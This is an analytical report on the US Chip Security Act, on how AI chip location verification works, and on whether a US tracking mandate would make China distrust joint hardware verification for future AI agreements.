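# US chip tracking mandates and Chinese acceptance of hardware verification for AI agreements

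## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions, often through shell companies in third countries, and Congress is close to passing a bill in response, the Chip Security Act, that would make sellers check where their chips are after export. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had approved attaching the bill to the annual defence package, which still has to pass. In a chip tracking mandate like this one, a single state requires by law that exported AI chips allow their location to be checked after sale.

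If the United States and China ever agree to limit how they develop AI, each will want to check that the other complies. Many of the proposed checks rely on the same chips that the mandate would track to prevent smuggling, and some rely on the same functions on those chips. A mandate that Beijing sees as a way for the United States to spy could discredit those functions before anyone offers to share them.

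### Why an agreement would look at chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel and moves data in and out of memory very fast. Developers use thousands of them together in data centres to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators, including the H100. Domestic accelerators are those designed by Chinese companies, such as Huawei's Ascend series.

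*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power ("compute") is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can withhold chips, which they cannot do with ideas. The number of operations a chip performs roughly indicates what a developer could have built with it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier developers cannot do without compute.

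Very few companies make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits. Inspectors could monitor new chips at a handful of factories, but chips that have already left are harder to track. Of roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it had identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent. An agreement would therefore need location data for much the same reason that American export officials do.

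Knowing where chips are does not show what they are computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that, unlike in older arms control, an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a forbidden one. An inspector would therefore need a record or proof of what the machines did. Hardware verification uses features of chips, or of devices attached to them, to check compliance with an agreement on AI. On-chip mechanisms are built into the AI chip, while off-chip mechanisms are inspections, sensors or separate devices around it.

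Two on-chip functions matter most in the dispute over the mandate. Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity or state, made with a secret key stored inside the chip. Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is, usually by timing its replies to a server at a known place.

### One state's check and a shared one

Congress would impose the mandate on its own. It would bind American exporters directly and their foreign customers in practice, but it would not cover chips that stay in the United States. China would be the target even if it owned no tracked chips, because the mandate is meant to detect when a chip that should be in, say, Malaysia has moved.

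Accounts differ on who would see the data. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group tied to the Center for AI Safety, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. It describes a system in which companies keep the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interprets the bill as also letting the Secretary of Commerce monitor exported chips and collect data from exporters. In both accounts, Americans would hold the data.

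Under joint verification, by contrast, all parties to an agreement control the system's design, keys and data, and it binds all of them. The most developed sketch of this is "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a proposed second processor that would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and check the chip's work against agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for a fully open-source design that anyone can audit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) goes further for countries that cannot trust a common design. Each bloc would supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if any of their outputs differed. Representatives of each major bloc would watch the factories. The system could release short statements of compliance and keep everything else private.

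Nobody has deployed anything like this. Ansari says on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations, still needs research and development. So the comparison is between a bill that may soon be law and a design that exists only on paper, and it would be a mistake to assume that the design would be trusted once deployed.

### The argument about customers

Most published criticism of the mandate concerns sales. CSIS warns that tracking features could make buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe look for suppliers they regard as more neutral. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s device whose encryption keys the US government could access. The chip gave European and Asian firms a chance to market privacy as an advantage. CSIS also cites allies who have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, but this is weaker evidence because, as CSIS acknowledges, cost and a wish for autonomy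 were also reasons.

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body for American technology firms, makes a similar case in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He predicts that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". He also objects that the latest version of the bill could lead to checks on the workloads chips run, which would go well beyond location. ITI's members sell the products in question. Flynn calls the allies' existing worries about American technology unfounded, but argues that they still lead to lost contracts.

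Other opponents doubt that tracking would work at all. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a chip in Singapore may serve an American company or a Chinese intermediary, and that you cannot tell which from its location.

Supporters deny that the mandate would introduce a backdoor or a kill switch. A backdoor is a hidden or undisclosed way for an outsider to read from or control a device, and a kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. The CAIS Action Fund maintains that the bill forbids both. It argues that a timed check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, would run as software under the owner's control, and could not read or stop the owner's work. But the sentence it quotes from the bill only bars anyone from construing the act as requiring a kill switch. It does not prohibit one. The Heritage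 Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* stresses that companies could choose their own method, including physical checks.

Supporters argue that tracking would help chip sales rather than hurt them. Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the bill in the Senate, presented it as a way to widen access to American technology without compromising security, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. If Washington cannot tell where chips go, it may block sales to whole regions, which also loses customers.

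### The argument about treaties

None of this is yet an argument about AI agreements. If a Gulf ministry buys from Huawei because it dislikes American tracking, Nvidia loses a sale, but Beijing does not become any less willing to admit inspectors. The mandate could also damage a negotiation without harming American exports at all. Flynn and Hoefer do not mention treaties. CSIS predicts that China "can and will" portray even limited tracking as American overreach, but it expects the result to be a stronger push for Chinese chips and digital sovereignty.

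The treaty argument draws on work by people who want hardware verification to succeed. Aarne and Petrie expect that early versions may be improvised and may not aim at international trust, and that such versions probably wouldn't be acceptable for international use in the long term. A sufficiently suspicious state might accept only a new design developed jointly from the start, for fear of weaknesses that no later review would find, even though adapting an existing commercial design would look cheaper and faster. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

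That is close to the claim under test, but not the same. Aarne and Petrie attribute the suspicion to what a rival's engineers could hide in a chip, which would worry Beijing even if Congress had never considered chip tracking. To blame the mandate, one has to show that it adds to this existing distrust.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue the opposite in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They hold that export controls offer a chance to test mechanisms that could later support broader agreements on AI, which would make the chip tracking mandate one such test.

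### Two strengths of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that chip tracking mandates make China refuse verification that it would otherwise accept. For this to be true, there must be some agreement that Beijing would sign without the mandates but will not sign because of them. If China would reject intrusive verification anyway, the mandates do not change whether it accepts verification, however angrily it reacts to them.

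The weak form of the claim is that China still signs, but the mandates lead it to demand more first. It insists on a new design where an adapted one would have been enough, Chinese-made components, no American functions on the chip, and perhaps repeal of the mandate as an opening concession.

The weak form of the claim is easier to believe, but it is not harmless. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He considers the total, five and a half to eight years, comparable to how long chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for such measures to work. A demand to start the design again could use up that time and so amount to a refusal in practice.

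### Four links

The strong form needs all of the following to be true.

1. Beijing sees the mandate as hostile.
2. This changes what China does, beyond what its other motives explain.
3. The distrust spreads from US-run tracking to joint verification. This spread is the carry-over.
4. No other method of verification gets around the problem.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems on a quick read. If, for illustration, each of the four links had a 70 per cent chance of holding once those before it held, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance.

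Hostile reception looks like the easiest to establish. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its H20 chip allowed tracking (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). A commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (Zeng, 2025), described the bill as a step towards "surveillance and control". It is harder to say what the hostility is aimed at, which could be the mandate, the export controls behind it, or dependence on American suppliers of any kind. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says only that the bill "appears" to have fuelled Chinese concerns.

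Changes in China's behaviour are hard to attribute to tracking because China had other motives for them. It was building up its own chip industry before anyone proposed tracking, and the export controls alone gave it reason to. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) observes that the push for a Chinese AI industry did not appear to slacken when Washington loosened those controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. If permission to buy better American chips did not change the policy, it is hard to believe that a location check is driving it. Chip purchases are also only a proxy for the behaviour that matters to the claim, which is what Chinese officials would accept in a negotiation.

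The claim depends mainly on whether Beijing's distrust of American chip tracking would carry over to a shared verification system, and that depends on what exactly Beijing distrusts. If it distrusts any chip that reports on itself to an outsider, a shared system has the same defect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends accurate location reports both for export controls and for international cooperation against the spread of AI hardware. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, and four include kill switches, which the American bill's supporters disavow. But if Beijing distrusts the operator, joint control would solve the problem, and a dispute over American tracking might even make joint control more attractive. An angry Chinese statement about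 a backdoor is consistent with both readings, so it is not enough to show which is correct.

The claim also depends on whether verification could work without on-chip mechanisms. Seven of the same eight proposals rely on inspectors at the site, and all four that include on-chip verification also include off-chip verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would put separate, narrow-purpose verification devices into data centres and run privacy-preserving checks in a data centre that both sides have verified. According to the paper, serious effort could make the verification of data-centre AI possible within a few years. The strong form of the claim holds only if such alternatives fail technically or Beijing distrusts them too. The weak form requires only that they be slower, more expensive or more intrusive than the on-chip check they replace.

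## How a chip's location is checked and whom the owner must trust

The best-known way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies to a server at a known place. Avellar and Grunewald expect that this method would satisfy the Chip Security Act, and Nvidia has built software that uses a similar approach.

Satellite positioning would be more precise, but a chip inside a data centre rarely gets a clear signal, and cheats can fake one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 comparison of the options by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who faked a GPS signal for about $200. It concludes that timing is the most promising method against an owner with a strong motive to cheat.

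### From a reply time to a distance

The exchange goes like this:

1. The server, which engineers call a landmark, starts a clock and sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back. Since the number is new, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key, which matches the secret key without revealing it.
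4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The signature ties the timing to one particular chip. Ordinary pings, the short messages computers exchange to measure delays, carry no signature, and *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (2018) warns that their timing can be manipulated. Most AI chips cannot carry out this exchange by themselves. According to a design note with no named author, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the ordinary processor next to the AI chip would handle the connection and should only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed.

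The distance follows from the speed of the signal:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal travelled at most 1,500 km there and back. The chip is therefore at most 750 km away, or about 500 km if the signal went through fibre.

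Suppose a company declares that a chip is in a data centre near Singapore, close to a landmark server, but someone has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a message from the server would take more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back, and in fibre it would take 26. A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. It does not prove that the chip is at the declared site, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away. To narrow the area down, the verifier needs reply times from more servers. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

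IAPS worked through a similar case with measured delays to a server in Osaka. Messages from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the server was within 933 km of Tokyo, which makes a location in China implausible. Messages from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds one way, which only places the server within 4,848 km of Shanghai. The Shanghai reading would be a reason to ask a chip's owner for an explanation, but not proof that the chip is in China, because the circle also covers Japan.

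### Why a fast reply is hard to fake

An owner can always delay a chip's reply, for instance by sending it on a detour, but cannot make it travel faster than light. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, therefore treat reply times as one-sided evidence. A fast reply shows that the chip is close to the server, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away, because network congestion or the owner could have caused the delay.

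Honest owners' chips will often reply slowly, because internet traffic follows arrangements between network companies that can take it far out of its way. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. IAPS also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. The verifier has to set a time limit, and an owner with a bad connection may miss it without having moved the chip. The unsigned note *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends taking about 20 readings in a row, keeping the fastest, and repeating the test over hours or days before accusing anyone.

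The American Security Fund, an advocacy group, and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, claim in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (2026) that nobody can make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. This is true if the verifier calculates with the speed of light in a vacuum. If the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds, IAPS warns, a well-funded adversary could use a faster private connection to make a chip appear somewhat closer. Using the vacuum speed prevents this, but it makes every circle of possible locations 50% wider than the fibre speed does. IAPS expects that many chips in permitted places, perhaps more than half, could then not be shown to be there.

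The check also works only after the owner has installed the chip, switched it on and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it cannot detect a diversion while the chip is on a ship or in a warehouse. A chip that never reports would eventually look suspicious too, but by then it may have been in China for months.

### How accurate the check is

In published trials, the precision of location checks ranges from city scale to continental scale, depending mostly on how close the nearest server is. Alpay and Alpay rented AI chips from cloud providers and timed messages to and from the machines that held them. In one run they used 30 measuring points, and the smallest circle they could place the chip within still had a radius of 3,168 km. They could exclude nine of eleven false locations from timing alone, but Reykjavik passed the test along with the claimed site in Sofia.

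A test with 167 measuring points placed an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 km of its declared site. A second test, with 168, placed a much newer B200 within 44 km, helped by one measuring point so close that its circle had a radius of only 79 km. Both tests ruled out all eleven false locations. Another measuring point was discarded from the B200 test because it reported a reply sooner than light could have made the trip from its registered position. Its operator had apparently registered the wrong position, so a verifier also has to check where the measuring servers are.

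Other studies report similar figures. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service, focused mainly on the United States, that found locations to within 100 km across much of the area. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where servers are dense. Errors of this size hardly matter when distinguishing Singapore from Shenzhen, but are a serious problem near borders such as the one between Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which is about 100 km from Gdansk.

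None of these trials involved a government trying to hide its chips. Alpay and Alpay did not use the vendor's attestation keys. They located each machine through its network connection and recognised the chip by small quirks in its timing. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but "rudimentary" prototype of the version that uses keys, on Nvidia's H100.

The mandate needs no servers in China, because a chip declared to be in Malaysia, for example, fails the test if it cannot answer quickly from there. Under an agreement with China, inspectors would want servers on Chinese soil, near the data centre where the declared chips are supposed to be. IAPS considers servers in China especially exposed to takeover by Chinese agencies. The unsigned note adds that China's internet filtering may lengthen delays or send traffic along unexpected routes. Even a mandate that worked well would not test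 location checks that use servers in China.

### What the owner takes on trust

An owner who agrees to the check depends on the vendor's keys, the vendor's firmware, the operator of the servers and whoever controls updates.

The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Only the chip should hold the secret key, but the owner cannot check whether the manufacturer kept a copy. Anyone with a copy could impersonate the chip from another location. The owner also relies on the manufacturer to issue certificates only for real chips. If two rival states used the system, the one that didn't control the certificates would have to worry that some certified chips don't exist.

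The verifier worries that the owner might extract the key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, notes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's key sits on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the functions around that key to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. A state that owns the chips has such access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider protecting the key the main security problem for this kind of check.

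IAPS distinguishes three kinds of adversary. The hardest to stop will spend heavily and do not mind if others find out. IAPS puts treaty verification in this category and calls for provably secure hardware or software. A location check that can catch a shell company in Malaysia may therefore be too weak for a treaty, and Beijing would have reason to object to it even if it trusted everyone involved.

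Tee and Happel propose to replace the key with a fingerprint, a pattern caused by tiny manufacturing differences between chips. In a trial on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, they matched 98.8 per cent of single readings to the right chip, and all of them when they used the better of two readings. Each reading took about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a location check because a variation of one millisecond corresponds to 100 km of fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an adversary could hide a chip's move within this variation. Someone would also have to record every chip's fingerprints before sale, so the owner would still have to trust whoever keeps those records.

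Firmware is the low-level software that runs inside the chip, and Nvidia does not publish most of it. Attestation can show that a chip is running the exact version the vendor approved, but not what that version does. "Verified firmware" means only that nobody has altered the firmware since the vendor signed it, though the term is often misunderstood to mean that the firmware is safe.

The server operator measures the times and keeps the records. Nvidia's optional Fleet Intelligence software times replies to servers that Nvidia runs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The American Security Fund and GeoComply want "trusted entities" to control the servers in "friendly jurisdictions", presumably ones friendly to Washington. A dishonest operator, or an intruder who controlled enough of the servers, could report false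 times. Of the four problems, this is the easiest to solve by sharing control, because a second government with the public keys could run its own servers and rely on its own clocks. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a suitably equipped chip could start the exchange itself, work out its location, and then prove only that it is in a permitted location.

Control over updates is harder to share. Chips accept new firmware if it carries the vendor's signature, which supporters of the mandate count as an advantage. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for location checks would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But the same update process could later be used to install something else. An owner who managed to inspect the firmware and found it harmless would have to inspect it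 again after every update. An owner who refused updates would go without security fixes and might also fail the location check.

Owners of Nvidia chips depend on Nvidia's firmware and updates with or without a mandate. Location verification makes them depend on the verification servers too, and a mandate would add an obligation to make sure those servers get an answer.

### What the check reveals

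A successful check shows which chip replied, that it is switched on, and roughly where it is. A series of checks may also show that someone has moved it. The exchange doesn't carry the owner's data or describe the chip's work. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip".

This is true of a single chip, but a government would be looking at thousands of them. IAPS suggests that regulators could use location data to find large clusters of chips and roughly estimate the size of the AI model being trained there. The data would have to be accurate to within a few kilometres, which is better than most of the trials achieved. However, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says the precision could be very high with a server very close to the chip. A state might reasonably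 regard a map of its largest data centres as sensitive, even without information about workloads.

Data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the owner would also have to open a path through the firewall for the landmark servers. The CAIS Action Fund notes that the bill allows on-site audits or certification instead for facilities with no outside connection.

### Locating a chip and disabling it

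When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, they raised tracking and remote shutdown together as "backdoor safety risks", TechInformed reported. The two are technically different functions. Locating a chip requires a key, a signature and a clock in the server. The server measures how long the chip takes to reply, which doesn't give it any way to control the chip.

Disabling the chip requires an added mechanism that slows or stops it, on command or when a permission expires. IAPS calls this "region locking" and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in the region where they were sold. To enforce such a lock by itself, the chip may need a reliable internal clock to measure the time since it last passed a check. A plain location check doesn't need one. AI Frontiers also expects that a secure lock could require more extensive changes to the chips. The Chinese complaint is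 therefore wrong on the engineering, because location verification does not imply a kill switch.

A Chinese official could find grounds for this suspicion in the literature, though, because many of the people who propose checking a chip's location also discuss restricting or disabling the chip. IAPS lists region locking among the steps regulators could take after a failed check. The unsigned note *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that chips could be slowed or deactivated when verification fails, once engineers have thoroughly tested the system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes location verification as a way for a regulator to find a chip and then act based on its location.

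The firmware update channel matters more here than the location check. A vendor that can replace a chip's firmware may be able to add a disabling function after the sale, whether or not the chip reports its location. Location data would help the vendor choose which chips to disable.

### Why a buyer cannot prove that a backdoor is absent

Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. A Chinese buyer could partly check this, because some kinds of kill switch can be tested for. A chip that needs regular permission to keep working will eventually stop if it is disconnected. If the buyer runs a disconnected chip for a year and it still works, it has no lock that expires within a year.

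A function that waits for a secret command is much harder to exclude, because testing only shows how a chip responds to the inputs tried. If the command were a 128-bit number, there would be about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take roughly 10^22 years. The buyer could watch the chip's network traffic instead, but a backdoor that nobody has used yet produces no traffic.

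The buyer would also struggle to check the chip by reading its design, since an H100 has about 80 billion transistors and Nvidia keeps the details secret. Because of this secrecy, Tee and Happel had to develop their fingerprint test by trial and error, even though they were only trying to measure the chip. Even with the full design, the buyer would need to know that the factory had built that design and nothing more. Examining the finished circuits closely enough usually destroys the chip, and a clean sample is weak evidence about the rest of a shipment. If someone had altered one chip in every hundred, the buyer would have to take apart about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one, assuming the inspectors recognised the alteration. The next firmware update could also change how the chip behaves.

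Nvidia plans to publish the code of its location software so that outside researchers can examine it, according to Deccan Chronicle. The code would show them what the software requests from the chip, but not what else the firmware and circuits can do. To learn more, the parties would have to inspect the hardware designs together, which the fully open mechanisms described in the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* would allow.

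The easiest way to protect a chip from remote commands is to keep it off outside networks. A timed location check removes at least part of that protection, because messages must pass in and out for it to work. This makes the chip less secure even if the check itself cannot read data or stop the chip.

If a backdoor existed, a regulator could prove it with a single demonstration, but Nvidia could not prove the absence of one by any demonstration. This is true of any foreign chip with closed firmware, with or without a mandate. Previously, a Chinese buyer could reason that Nvidia would not want to sabotage its own customers, because discovery would ruin its business. A mandate weakens that assurance because American law would then oblige Nvidia to report where its customers' chips are, even if it obliged the company to report nothing else.

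## What Washington has required and how it has justified it

As of early December 2026, American law does not yet require chip tracking, but a bill that would mandate it is close to passage in Congress. The Commerce Department's new rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies does not mandate tracking. Nvidia has its own tracking requirement for some customers abroad, and American agents have reportedly hidden trackers in shipments of servers.

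### Foster's plan and the first bill

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, was preparing a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking and disabling chips. The rules would require checks that exported chips were where their licences allowed, and would stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. The second requirement would come close to a kill switch, because someone other than the owner would decide whether a chip could start.

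Foster then became an original co-sponsor of the House version of the Chip Security Act, which Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced that same month, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Senator Cotton introduced the Senate version on 8 May. The bill did not require the boot rule, but it included a similar measure in a list of measures to study.

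The Senate text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. It also gave the Secretary a year to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is computing. Exporters would then have two more years to include any of these methods the Secretary judged appropriate. Senator Cotton's office said the longer timetable would suit the years it takes to develop a new generation of chips.

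When Chinese regulators raised remote shutdown with Nvidia in July 2025, they could point to a bill that would require the US government to study ways of altering chips after sale.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also published in July 2025, recommended that agencies and industry explore location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, but it did not require chipmakers to do anything. Its main effect was to give the bill's sponsors a presidential document to cite.

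### How the bill changed

Huizenga tried twice to attach the bill to the annual defence package. His August 2025 draft was unfinished, with a bracketed question about what record the government is supposed to keep (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). It did not become law. He offered a much fuller text in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

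| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export-controlled advanced chips and computers that contain them | Similar, but only those marketed for AI data centres | Data-centre chips only, with ordinary processors and network switches exempt |
| Check | Location verification by software, firmware, hardware or physical means | Location verification, with audits, company certificates and timed replies as examples | Any method that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", with similar examples |
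| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to the government | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Further measures to study | Protection against tampering, workload verification, ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Protection against tampering and any other suitable method | The same as in August 2025 |
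| Exclusions | None | Kill switches, geofencing, hardware-based location checks | Kill switches, geofencing, location checks that need physical changes to hardware |

Geofencing here means making a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area, which IAPS calls region locking.

Under the June 2026 text, an exporter could comply by sending someone to count the chips. An American company that runs a data centre abroad could attest that it still controls all the chips there. The timed check from a "trusted landmark server" is another option, and Commerce may require different methods for different regions and companies. The mandate could therefore take effect without requiring any particular chip to respond to a location check. Commerce has yet to write the rule that would partly determine how far the mandate discredits on-chip verification.

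The first compulsory check would also come long after the vote. Commerce would report to Congress after 210 days, propose regulations after 270 and finish the rule within a year. If the bill passes this month on those terms, the requirement may not apply until December 2027. Commerce would then study improvements each year from 2028 to 2031, and any it made compulsory could take effect as late as 2033. For now, foreign governments can react only to the proposal and the argument around it, because there is no working system to judge.

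A change to the reporting duty could produce more reports. Under the May 2025 bill, a report required credible information that a chip had moved, reached the wrong user or been tampered with. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, still described the duty that way in March 2026. Under the June text, Commerce could ask for a report whenever the check fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country, once the owner has had reasonable time to fix the problem. A slow network can make a chip fail a timed check, so some of those reports would concern chips that never moved.

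All three versions of the bill let Commerce keep a register showing the location and current user of every covered chip. The June text extends the duty to supply this information from licence holders to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. This supports the CSIS reading of the bill over the CAIS Action Fund's, because even if companies held the raw location data, the government could demand enough information to map the chips' locations itself.

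### What the exclusions leave open

The text excludes kill switches but does not ban them, so the Secretary might still be able to require one. The list containing the exclusion also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export control law, and another part of the text allows the department to require enhanced mechanisms later. A court might well read the exclusion as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches at all, although Congress could easily have settled the matter with a plain ban.

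After May 2025, the bill dropped workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips from its list of things to study. Both later versions still require Commerce to examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Flynn's worry that the bill could lead to checks on workloads may rest on that phrase.

The revisions nevertheless removed the features that Beijing had most reason to fear. The May 2025 bill had covered more kinds of chip, ordered studies of more intrusive measures and not ruled out any measures. Nvidia and its customers had their own reasons to want the revisions, and there is no sign that Congress made them to reassure China.

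The June text also contains a waiver that lets Commerce suspend the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its other powers have not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. A deal with another state is not among the grounds, so if Beijing made dropping tracking a condition of an agreement, an administration that wanted to accept would probably need a new law. It could still make the mandate less irritating to Beijing by accepting audits instead of timed checks.

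### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and some were inside the servers. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips.

These were separate devices that investigators had added to particular shipments. They did not use the chips' keys or firmware, and they were not evidence that Nvidia had built anything into its products. Unlike a timed check, they could follow a server while it was switched off in a lorry or a warehouse.

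For a suspicious buyer, the trackers are a stronger reason for distrust than the bill. The bill describes its checks in public, and supporters argue that owners would control the software. The Reuters account describes American agents opening commercial shipments and hiding devices in them without telling the recipient. A Chinese official who doubts that the United States would stop at the disclosed check could cite the trackers without understanding the chip. They would remain a reason for distrust even if Congress dropped the bill, so the distrust could not be attributed to the mandate alone.

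### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The Ripon Advance gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Either way, the bill met little resistance. A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Asianet Newsable also connects the bill to an earlier conclusion by the House's select committee on China that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to build its AI model.

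The bill then moved together with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in decisions on chip exports, and its latest version would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the equipment that China needs to make chips. All three would go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence authorisation bill, according to a report carried by Senator Banks' office on 15 July (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

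This makes Beijing's reaction harder to interpret. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported Chinese objections to the three measures as a group, so it is hard to attribute the anger to tracking. China may have been objecting to losing access to the chips and the machines, which would hurt it more.

The defence bill moved slowly. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, a Senate vote to open debate failed on 14 July because of disputes over Iran and the size of the budget. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, apparently without Huizenga's amendment. The House version lacked chip provisions comparable to those proposed in the Senate, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions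 in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version.

Accounts of the Senate bill in November differ slightly. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* says the Senate version already included all three measures, while Kasanmascheff describes chip restrictions in a proposed amendment. The administration had given technical help and added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act but, according to The Korea Times, had not endorsed the bills.

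### Chips that stay put and serve Chinese customers

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule about remote access to chips, according to the news agency IANS. A Chinese company that cannot buy restricted chips can rent time on them in another country, without the chips ever leaving the place named on their export licence. Chinese companies have done this in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to train AI models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

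The rule took effect on 19 November. Kasanmascheff explains that it requires a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre's operator may also need a licence if it starts using chips that are already installed to serve such a company on a large scale. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House has passed, would let Commerce require licences for the remote access itself.

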